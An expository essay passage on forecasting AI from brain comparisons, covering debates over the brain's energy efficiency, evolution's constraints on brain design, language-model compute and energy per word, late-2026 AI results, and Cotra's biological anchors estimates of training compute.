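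Another contributor, spxtr, tested the tile model on a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. When 1 watt of signal goes in, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 are lost as heat. The cable could carry 160 billion bits a second, by the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. The heat loss is therefore a little over 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly 200 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range. Cannell responded that his model gives the right answer for such cables if the tiles are longer, with a length set by how far an electron travels between collisions. That change may make the model work for cables, but a minimum that depends on the kind of wire is a fact about materials and engineering, so it can't show that no future wire will do better.

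The contest ended in July 2023, and Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil won $150 each, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The awards do not indicate who was right, because Gietelink Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman, had said from the start that he would reward new technical arguments and not judge who had won the debate. But the debate made him much more sceptical of Cannell's view, which he had once given a talk on. He now thinks the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he still finds many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design sensible.

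Cannell, too, conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation" after a commenter complained that "near thermodynamic limits" suggests a much stronger claim than the one he was defending. He uses "conventional" for computers that lose the energy of every bit they erase, as all commercial chips do.

### How the cortex spends its energy

The human cerebral cortex uses far more energy to send signals than to compute. Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated both amounts in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*. They revised their estimates in a later draft, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, and in the paper they published in 2021. The published figures are 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much, for long-distance communication.

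Computers have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* puts the energy needed to add two 32-bit numbers at about 20 femtojoules, and the energy needed to fetch them from memory at 1.3 million femtojoules. So Cannell is right that communication uses most of the energy in both brains and chips, even though his lower bound on the energy it needs does not hold.

Levy and Calvert also estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the physical minimum energy. Their other figures give a similar result. In the first draft they calculated that a neuron handles a little over 7 bits a second. If the cortex has 20 billion neurons and uses 0.1 watts for computation, each bit takes about 7×10^-13 joules, which is more than 200 million times the Landauer limit. They still describe this energy use as optimal, because in their model a neuron gets the most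 information for its energy when the total includes the energy used for communication.

An earlier paper from the same group shows that how close a neuron seems to physical limits depends heavily on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) also found that a neuron uses more than 10^8 times the minimum energy. They then attributed 99.998% of that energy to communication within the neuron, and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation is close to the best that physics allows.

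*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about the brain as a whole. It puts the Landauer limit for the brain's activity at 2.37 watts and estimates that the brain actually uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, which makes it 79% efficient. For the limit to be 2.37 watts, the brain would have to erase about 8×10^20 bits per second, or more than 8 billion per neuron. This number comes from counting each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage as information that replaces the old stretch. Levy and Calvert's figure is about 7 bits per second per neuron, so the two papers differ by a factor of about a billion in how much information a neuron handles.

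The smaller number is the better guide for forecasting, because a machine has to reproduce the signals neurons send one another, and there is no reason to think it has to reproduce every fluctuation in their voltage. Counting the information in those fluctuations would probably overstate the brain's efficiency.

### Which limit, and which work

Much of the disagreement disappears once each figure stands next to the standard behind it.

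| Source | Work that counts as useful | Limit | Brain's energy use compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The brain's computation, with no detailed count | Landauer | 500,000 times |
| Levy and Calvert | About 7 bits per neuron per second | Landauer | 10^8 times |
| *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* | All the information in neurons' voltages | Landauer | 1.26 times |
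| Cannell | Multiplications at up to 8 bits, and the wiring between them | Conventional computers of the brain's size | Within about 10 times |

Yudkowsky and Cannell can both be roughly right, because the brain can be very far from the Landauer limit and still be close to the best that conventional parts can do. The critics have the stronger argument about the fundamental physics. A bit can be reliable without losing 1 electronvotl in every operation, and sending it along a wire has no minimum energy loss that grows with distance. Neuroscientists don't yet know how precise a synapse needs to be, and engineers don't yet know whether anyone can mass-produce reversible chips or switches that work at a millivolt. A forecaster who expects six orders of magnitude of improvement is betting that someone will mass-produce one or the other.

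The two camps give fairly similar estimates for conventional chips. According to Carlsmith, chips in 2020 used 10^5 to 10^6 times the Landauer limit for each bit they erased, and experts expected progress to level off at 10^3 to 10^5 times that limit. Cannell thought the GPUs of 2021 were 10 to 100 times above their practical limit.

Newer chips have used up some of that room. The V100 of 2017 draws 300 watts, so each FLOP takes about 10^9 times the Landauer limit. For the Rubin, the figure is about 1.4×10^7. Most of this 75-fold gain comes from using lower-precision numbers. By the 8n² rule, a 16-bit multiplication on the V100 erases 2,048 bits and a 4-bit one on the Rubin erases 128. The energy per erased bit fell only about fivefold, from 500,000 times the limit to about 100,000. This calculation is rough because it treats every FLOP as a multiplication and ignores the power used to move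 data. If it is about right, and if progress levels off where those experts expected, conventional chips have at most another factor of 100 to gain, and designers can't gain much more by lowering precision because they are already down to 4 bits.

If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, the brain gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. The Rubin gets half that, so chips at the limit, 100 times as efficient as the Rubin, would be about 50 times as efficient as the brain in arithmetic. If the brain instead performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the same chips would reach only half its efficiency. The forecast of how far hardware can surpass the brain therefore depends as much on the brain estimate as on the physics.

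Energy efficiency also affects the date less than Cannell's argument suggests, because developers can use more energy. In the comments on the prize announcement, Byrnes considered a machine that matches a person but uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, which is less than most workers earn in rich countries. Cannell agreed that the supply of GPUs was by far the tighter constraint at the time. He added that the world generated less than 5 terawatts of electricity, all of which would run at most 250 million such machines. With chips 100 times as efficient, the same power would run 25 billion.

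## Judging how well designed the brain is for thinking

An efficient chip can run a wasteful program. To put a million names in alphabetical order, a program that compares every name with every other makes about 5×10^11 comparisons, while a good sorting method makes about 2×10^7. The first does 25,000 times as much work on the same chip, at the same energy per comparison. So even if the brain were at the Landauer limit, its methods of thinking could be poor, and machines could then match people with far fewer FLOP/s than the estimate for the brain.

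### Slow steps and noisy parts

Neurons are so slow that a brain can take only about 100 consecutive steps in half a second, which is one reason to expect that better methods than the brain's exist. Neuroscientists call this limit the 100-step rule, and it applies to anything a person can do at a glance. Even unusually fast neurons, such as those bats use for echolocation, reach only 1,000 spikes a second. A processor running at a billion cycles a second completes 500 million cycles in half a second.

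A machine with time for only a few steps needs more parts to do the same work. An ordinary program multiplies two four-digit numbers in a few dozen simple steps. A machine limited to two or three steps could instead store all 100 million possible products and look up the right one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky imagines building a spreadsheet on a computer that runs at 100 cycles a second, which might take a billion processors working in parallel.

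The argument is convincing for step-by-step reasoning, but the brain does much of its work in parallel. In vision, neurons can process every patch of an image at the same time, so their slowness is much less of a handicap. Today's AI systems also make less use of fast chips than the argument implies. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a large model typically passes each token through about a hundred layers before starting on the next. Like the brain, it does an enormous amount in parallel and takes few steps in sequence. It can take more steps by writing out its reasoning or running an ordinary program, much as people use pencil and paper.

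Yudkowsky similarly argues that a noisy machine needs many parts doing the same job to imitate a precise one, while a precise machine can imitate a noisy one by adding random numbers. Averaging over 100 neurons with independent errors makes a signal only ten times as accurate, so exact 16-bit addition would take more synapses than transistors.

But it is unclear how much of thinking needs that kind of precision. AI companies have been moving towards less precise 4-bit numbers because their models work nearly as well with them. If trained networks can work with numbers this crude, noisy synapses may do little harm to perception or ordinary conversation. They are a much bigger handicap in long exact calculations, where a single error ruins the result.

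These arguments are good reasons to expect some inefficiency, especially in exact step-by-step reasoning, but Yudkowsky doesn't derive his hundredfold figure from a measurement.

### What evolution had to work with

Engineers can also avoid many of the constraints under which the brain evolved, such as a limited food supply. The brain uses about 20 of the body's roughly 100 watts, so a person with a brain twice as large would need about a fifth more food every day, including during a famine. An AI company that wants a larger machine can buy more chips and electricity.

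Size is another constraint on the brain. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, though biologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply does more to limit brain growth before birth. After birth, the skull still has to hold the brain and the neck has to support it. The hardware for an artificial mind can be much larger, since a data centre can fill several buildings.

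The genome limits how much of the brain's design parents can pass on. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp estimates in *More than MACs* that the brain's synapses hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, roughly 80,000 to 800,000 times as much as the genome. The genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse, so it has to encode general rules for how the brain grows and learns.

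Natural selection is also a poor way to search for intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom explain. A cleverer animal may need more energy and take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of cleverness. An animal whose life is short and dangerous has little time to benefit from learning better. Much selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, which keep evolving to overcome it. Selection can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even when a very different design would be better. In the vertebrate eye, for example, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes have their fibres behind the retina and no blind spot, but no series of small improvements has turned our kind of eye into theirs.

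These constraints are better evidence that machines can surpass people than that they can match people with little computation. A data centre can be larger than a skull, but if it runs the same methods as the brain, it needs just as many operations for each thought. Limited energy may even have improved the brain's methods, since an animal that could find its food with half as many spikes would need less food. The limits of the genome and of evolution's poor search are more relevant to the quality of the brain's methods, because they restrict which designs evolution could find.

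### Old abilities and new ones

Evolution has had much more time to shape some abilities than others. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and our ancestors have needed to see and move for most of that time. The human line split from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or roughly 200 generations. That is far too few for evolution to have built a part of the brain for algebra, so people do algebra with neurons that evolved for other purposes.

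If the brain's skill at a task depends on how long evolution has been selecting for it, the brain should be hard to beat at seeing and moving, and easy to beat at arithmetic and formal reasoning. The roboticist Moravec made this argument in the 1980s. It helps explain why IBM's Deep Blue computer could beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when robots could barely cross a cluttered room. Yudkowsky similarly points out that evolution has had much less time to improve the brain's software for general intelligence than to improve neurons, which are far older.

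Robots can still learn some skilled movements, even though evolution has had a long time to refine ours. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, describes robots that folded clothes successfully 778 times across nine types of garment, a success rate of 99.1%. The researchers credit a strong base model already trained on a large amount of data, and report that it could learn new behaviours from a single demonstration. Folding clothes is a small part of what human hands can do, but cloth bends unpredictably and was long a standard example of something robots couldn't handle.

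Differences between people also suggest that the brain is not optimal for abstract thought. Very few people could prove an important new theorem, yet a great mathematician's brain has about as many neurons as anyone else's and uses about as much energy. Brain volume accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in people's intelligence test scores. Education can also greatly expand a person's abilities without adding neurons.

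So the hardware of an ordinary brain is probably enough for much better abstract thinking than it usually does. A forecaster's brain estimate therefore covers a wide range of mathematical ability, from people who struggle with fractions to the best mathematicians alive. The range is narrower for abilities that evolved earlier. Nearly everyone can recognise a face or walk across a room while talking, as one would expect if selection has already removed most of the variation that mattered.

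### How lucky evolution was

A method can be wasteful and still very hard to find. The philosopher David Chalmers, among others, argues that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too, before long.

The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe weakens this argument, because all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens. Whether its evolution here is still evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve depends on how observers should reason about their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading views with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if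 you were randomly chosen from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, which cancels the evidence from the number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

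The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Under this assumption, even evidence of a trillion trillion to one against that view would hardly matter. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find this objectionable, since the conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that intelligence evolved here doesn't show how easily it evolves, so a forecaster has to look for other evidence.

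Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Observers would exist whether or not their planet also had clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't explain these cases. They suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to complex learning isn't extraordinarily hard.

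The evidence has gaps. Octopuses and crows may think in ways that can't develop into anything like human intelligence, just as a chess program can't develop into a scientist. These animals also inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, whose evolution may have been very lucky. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

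The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Among the planets where all n steps happen in time, the share that finish by a given point is

share = (fraction of the habitable period used)^n

Earth can probably support life for about another billion years, so humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through its habitable period. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, each a lucky accident, then 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that produced intelligent life would have done so this early. With 100 steps, only about two in 10 billion would have, so a long chain of hard steps is unlikely. The same model implies that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

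These clues suggest that evolution needed little luck to get from simple nervous systems to brains like an ape's, and perhaps at most one lucky step to get from there to ours. That is moderately encouraging for anyone trying to build intelligence, but that one step could still be the hardest for engineers. None of this evidence helps estimate how many operations a good design needs.

### How much computing a language model uses

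Machines that already do some of the brain's work provide more direct evidence. Take a language model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Many large models contain more parameters than this but activate only some of them at a time, and only the active ones count here. The model does about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition:

2 × 32 billion = 6.4×10^10 FLOP per token

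6.4×10^10 × 50 tokens per second = 3.2×10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 1/300 of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain. The calculation leaves out the extra computation needed to look back over a long text, which can be considerable.

At fifty tokens a second, the model also writes much faster than people talk. A word is about two tokens, so it writes 1,500 words a minute, compared with about 200 in conversation. At the pace of speech, it would need only 4.3×10^11 FLOP/s, about 1/2,300 of 10^15.

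| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Compared with the model at 50 tokens a second | Compared with the model at the pace of speech |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 times as much | 23 times |
| 10^15 | 310 times | 2,300 times |
| 10^17 | 31,000 times | 230,000 times |

The gap could exist because the brain estimate is too high or because the brain uses poor methods for language. It could also exist because the brain does much more than produce words. While someone talks, their brain is also interpreting what they see, keeping them upright and storing memories of the conversation. Assuming 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain and the pace of speech, the gap shrinks from 2,300 times to 23 if only 1% of the brain's computing produces the words. Nobody knows the right percentage, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that producing fluent, well-informed text takes far fewer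 than 10^15 FLOP/s.

Computing per second is a misleading measure for hard problems, because developers can let a model work for longer or run many copies at once. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a person's brain does 2.9×10^19 FLOP in an eight-hour working day. With the same amount of computing, the model, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, could read or write about 450 million tokens. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) use tokens very quickly. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If tokens cost $10 a million on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would buy 240 million tokens, which would take a model of this size 1.5×10^19 FLOP, about half of the brain's daily total. If tokens cost $1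 a million, they would take five times the brain's total. OpenAI's models may also use more than 32 billion parameters per token. On demanding work, a machine's advantage in computing could therefore be far smaller than 300 times, and it may have none.

### Energy per word

The brain has long been the standard example of efficient thinking, but *More than MACs* finds that language models now use less energy for each word. Olin-Ammentorp starts from the median pace of conversation, 200 words a minute. At 20 watts, the brain uses

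20 joules per second / 3.33 words per second = 6 joules per word

He compared this with published measurements for 12 language models running on Nvidia processors, counting two tokens as one word. The models generally used clearly less than 6 joules. He counts all the energy the brain uses, including the energy for keeping the body alive, because a person can't switch those processes off to talk.

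This result depends on batching. Fetching a model's parameters from memory takes a fixed amount of energy, k, and each user's token takes a further amount, m. If a chip serves b users at once, the energy per token is

(m × b + k) / b = m + k / b

With many users the fixed part almost disappears.

The advantage from batching may matter less on newer chips. When the 32-billion-parameter model serves a single user at 4 bits per parameter, the chip has to fetch 16 gigabytes for each token. An H100 processor, which moves up to 3.3 terabytes a second and draws about 700 watts, could generate at most about 100 words a second, at about 7 joules each. The Rubin could generate nearly 700 words a second, at about 3 joules each. These are best cases that leave out cooling and the rest of the server, but by these estimates a model of this size could roughly match a person's energy per word even without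 batching.

Joules per word is a crude measure of thinking, though, because some words take much more thought than others. Suppose someone spends a 40-hour week on the kind of referee report Carlsmith uses as a test, and writes 1,000 words. Their brain uses about 2.9 million joules in those hours, or 2,900 joules per word, almost 500 times the figure for conversation. A model that reasons at length also writes far more words than appear in its final answer. A fair comparison would measure the energy the brain and the model each use to finish a piece of work of equal quality, which we can't work out from the figures for conversation.

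### Learning from fewer words

The best evidence that the brain is well designed is how little data it needs. In *Hostages*, the mathematician Ernesto Mordecki (2026) estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, while developers train the largest language models on about 10^13 words or tokens. He calls such comparisons crude and doesn't explain where the human figure comes from. Over 18 years, 10^8 words is about 15,000 a day, or 76 minutes of talk at 200 words a minute. Hearing 10^9 words would take nearly 13 hours a day, so the true figure for most people is probably nearer 10^8.

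At two tokens per word, 10^13 tokens is 5×10^12 words, or 5,000 to 50,000 times as many as a person encounters. Listening to them all at the pace of conversation, without stopping, would take about 48,000 years.

Some of this gap exists because the comparison leaves out what children learn through their eyes and hands. In Moravec's simple model of the retina, each eye sends the brain ten reports a second about each of a million patches, or about 4×10^15 reports in 18 years of waking life. That is 400 times the number of tokens in the training data, though most of these reports are nearly the same as the one before. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well, so visual data can't be the main explanation.

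People are also born with brains that evolution has shaped, which some see as a kind of training before birth, but the genome is too small for this to account for everything. A model with 10^11 to 10^12 parameters takes up 50 to 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which is 70 to 700 times the size of the genome. Evolution therefore can't have passed on knowledge as detailed as a trained model's. It could have passed on a very good way of learning, which is the kind of design engineers would like to find.

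A more serious objection is that people and models don't learn the same things. A large model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which nobody learns from 10^8 words. Some of the extra data goes toward this breadth. Text was also cheap and plentiful, so developers had little reason to use less of it, and today's methods may not show how little data a machine could learn from. Even so, a factor of thousands is large, and the brain's way of learning is probably better than the standard way of training language models from scratch.

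The brain also keeps learning while it works. In a typical AI system, training and use are separate phases, so information a model produces one day may have to be retrieved from saved notes the next. People take in new information at once and consolidate it during sleep. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human body, running at 100 watts, uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Training the largest models takes far more.

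A company can copy a trained model as many times as it likes, while each new person has to spend decades learning. Training a model can therefore be worthwhile even if it takes thousands of times the energy and data a person needs. In a forecast based on the brain, how efficiently a machine learns mainly affects the cost of producing the first one. It affects the cost of running each copy only in jobs where the machine has to keep learning.

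### Why ability doesn't cross a single line

The results of late 2026 are very uneven across kinds of work. If machines became as capable as people when they reached a certain number of FLOP/s, they would instead reach human level in most kinds of work at about the same time.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in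 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after dozens of people had compiled it and several independently written programs had checked it.

Two days before Alpöge released the proof, the company OpenAI published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how AI agents perform on its own research. The company estimated how often agents complete tasks without human help, and EconoTimes gives the results:

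| Kind of task | Earlier success rate | Success rate in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | not given | 79% |
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | not given | 25% |

AI helped settle the most famous open problem in mathematics in the same autumn that a leading company's agents, working without help, failed at most tasks that would take a researcher an afternoon. The comparison is inexact because the models came from different companies, and the proof is one great success while OpenAI's figures are averages. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March isn't a pure measure of ability. The proof also had human help.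 According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

But differences between companies can't explain the variation within OpenAI's own figures. The company's agents succeeded about three times as often at watching training runs as at writing code to run models. Part of the reason is probably that some work is easier to check. Lean rejects a false step at once, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. Code that serves millions of users has to be fast and reliable on particular hardware, and its faults may show up only later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes earlier OpenAI data in which agents also did little high-level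 planning. More than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

These differences make a single brain-equivalent number much less useful than it looks. The most demanding tasks determine Carlsmith's F, but with the software available in a given year, some tasks need far less computing. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the fastest supercomputer in the world did about 1.5×10^12 operations a second, less than a six-hundredth of 10^15. Other tasks can't be done with any amount of computing until somebody finds the right program. Single chips passed 10^15 FLOP/s in the early 2020s, several years before robots folded clothes as reliably as those in Import AI's report.

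Even a sound estimate based on the brain is therefore not enough to predict when AI will be able to do a particular task. Mathematics, factory work and AI research probably require very different things, so a forecaster has to consider each one separately.

Machines are also unlikely ever to be exactly as good as people at everything. Software was already superhuman in many fields in 2012, when Shulman and Bostrom thought uniformly human-level performance was unlikely, except perhaps in a close emulation of a human brain. By the time a machine catches up with people at the last task, it will probably have been far better than them at most others for years.

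## Going from running a mind to building one

In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku was fast enough to run about 40 programs at once that each need 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. But by one estimate from that year, Fugaku would have taken more than two billion years to train such a program.

That estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), better known as Bio Anchors. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that many, whereas Moravec and Bostrom had estimated when computers could run something like a brain. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she couldn't measure the FLOP required. She took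 six guesses from biology, called anchors, gave each a probability distribution and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

### A lifetime of learning

The lowest anchor is the computing that a person's brain does while growing up. Cotra allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for someone to reach their peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That much computing would have cost about $10 million in 2020, when a dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP. It is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied the amount of computing by 1,000, a number she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because artificial networks need far more experience than people do and partly to allow for what evolution has built into a baby's brain. A person would need about 100 of these 32-year lifetimes to read the text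 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft, but neither program was transformative.

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's median again, from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, because no company had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar's training cost only about $1 million. If that much computing were enough, or even a few hundred times as much, some company would probably have noticed and paid for it. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted amounts up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the anchor's distribution. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

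### The whole of evolution

At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat the search that produced brains in the first place. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. To estimate how much computing all their brains did at any one time, Cotra treats our average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumes that 10^21 of them were alive:

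10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Counting only worms makes less difference than one might expect. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the 7 billion people alive in 2020 together did about 7×10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms, and there were no people for nearly all of those 600 million years.

Cotra's figure for this anchor is 10^41, but later accounts differ. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, also gives 10^41, while the blog's 2026 retrospective gives 10^45. The 10^43 in Yudkowsky's essay is his recollection of someone else's estimate from about 2006. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) used a thermodynamic method and got upper bounds of 2×10^40 and 6×10^40, fairly close to Cotra's figure. Confusing 10^41 with 10^45 would move this anchor's date by about seven years at the growth rate Cotra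 expected for effective compute.

Engineers could almost certainly do better than evolution did. By Cotra's figures, training AlphaStar took about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. AlphaStar should therefore be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons, yet it beat professional StarCraft players. Evolution also involved far larger populations than the search needed, and it selected animals by whether they survived and bred, which depends heavily on luck.

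Cotra gave a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, as long as developers also had the right data and environments. That condition may be hard to meet, because animals evolved in a world that nobody had to simulate, and the 10^41 FLOP covers only their brains. The 90% includes a 10% weight on the evolution anchor. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that no anchor was high enough.

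### A network the size of a brain

Cotra put most of her weight, 65%, on a neural network that uses somewhat more computing than a brain and learns the way networks did in 2020. Her formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's running compute in FLOP/s, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples the model has to learn from, which grows with the model's size. H is the length of each example in seconds of the model's own experience. Cotra estimated from earlier networks that K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8.

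The calculation starts from the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra multiplies this by ten, judging that the designs of 2020 were rather less efficient than nature's. F is therefore 10^16 FLOP/s.

Cotra gets P from the ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks. Those networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s per parameter. She chose about 30, which gives 3×10^14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in a brain.

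The number of examples is then

1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8 = 6.5×10^14

or about two for each parameter. If each example lasts 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, the total is

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5×10^14 = 2×10^35 FLOP

Cotra's median for this version is 3×10^34, about a seventh as much. The difference probably arises because she multiplied whole probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians.

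This formula nearly doubles any error in the brain estimate, measured in orders of magnitude. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Cotra thought, F is ten times as large. P is also ten times as large, so the model needs 6.3 times as many examples, and the training total rises 63-fold. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers four orders of magnitude. Using both ends of it in the calculation above gives training totals from 5×10^31 to 8×10^38 FLOP, which covers more than seven orders of magnitude.

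### How long before a model knows it did well

H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length and other writers often call the task horizon, was her biggest source of uncertainty. Training makes small changes to a model and keeps those that help. H measures how much experience the model needs, on average, before anyone can tell whether a change helped. A prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, but if a model is learning to run a company, it may take years to tell whether a decision was good.

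Cotra used three ranges for H. The short one runs from 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium one goes up to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours, and the long one goes up to 32 years, with a median of about a year. Moving from one range to the next multiplies the training total by at least 1,000.

In arguing for long horizons, she claimed that a transformative model would have to learn new jobs about as quickly as people do. The standard training method has always needed far more examples than a person does, so she thought developers would have to train the model to learn well, and would have to watch it learn something difficult to find out whether it could. Evolution worked in a similar way, since animals survived and bred partly according to how well they learned, and each generation took months or years.

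But there are several ways to shorten the horizon. Human judges can reward sensible steps without waiting for the result, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before it prevents a filling. A model can make a complicated decision through many short steps of reasoning and practise each kind separately. Some long tasks may also need only a few long examples, because the part that takes a long time is simple. Cotra puts a typical game of the video game Dota at about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program beat strong human players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, because its fast tactics were good enough to make up for its mediocre strategy.

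Real training would mix tasks of many lengths, and their average length depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, tasks range from one second to about 32 years. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computing. Nobody knew the right share for a transformative model, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that horizons are quite hard to use for quantitative predictions of training compute. Since H can vary by nine orders of magnitude in Cotra's model, better neuroscience could not have narrowed her forecast much.

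### The genome as a blueprint

The last anchor uses the same formula but sets P at 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. This is 400,000 times smaller than the P for the brain-sized network. The idea is that evolution searched through possible genomes, a far smaller set than all possible brains, and perhaps human engineers can do the same. Cotra combined this P with a horizon of about five years and got a median of 3×10^33 FLOP.

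The anchor requires only that the design of a human brain fits into a human genome. Astral Codex Ten objects that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as long as ours. This shows that a long genome doesn't make an organism clever, but it doesn't refute the anchor.

Cotra's own objection is better. Mice have genomes about as long as ours. If the genome's size determined how much training a good learner needs, developers in 2020 could have spent a little over $2 million to train a small model that picks up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She estimated that this would have cost $200 million with an ordinary network. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way but had achieved nothing so impressive, so the lower figure was probably wrong. She also doubted that anyone could quickly design a network in which so few parameters control so much computation.

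These are all of Cotra's anchors, in order of the computing they require:

| Anchor | Calculation | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds × 1,000, then raised because nobody had done it | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | F × H × K × P^α, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same, with P = 7.5×10^8 and H from 1 to 32 years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
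| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | The same, with P = 3×10^14 and H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | The same, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
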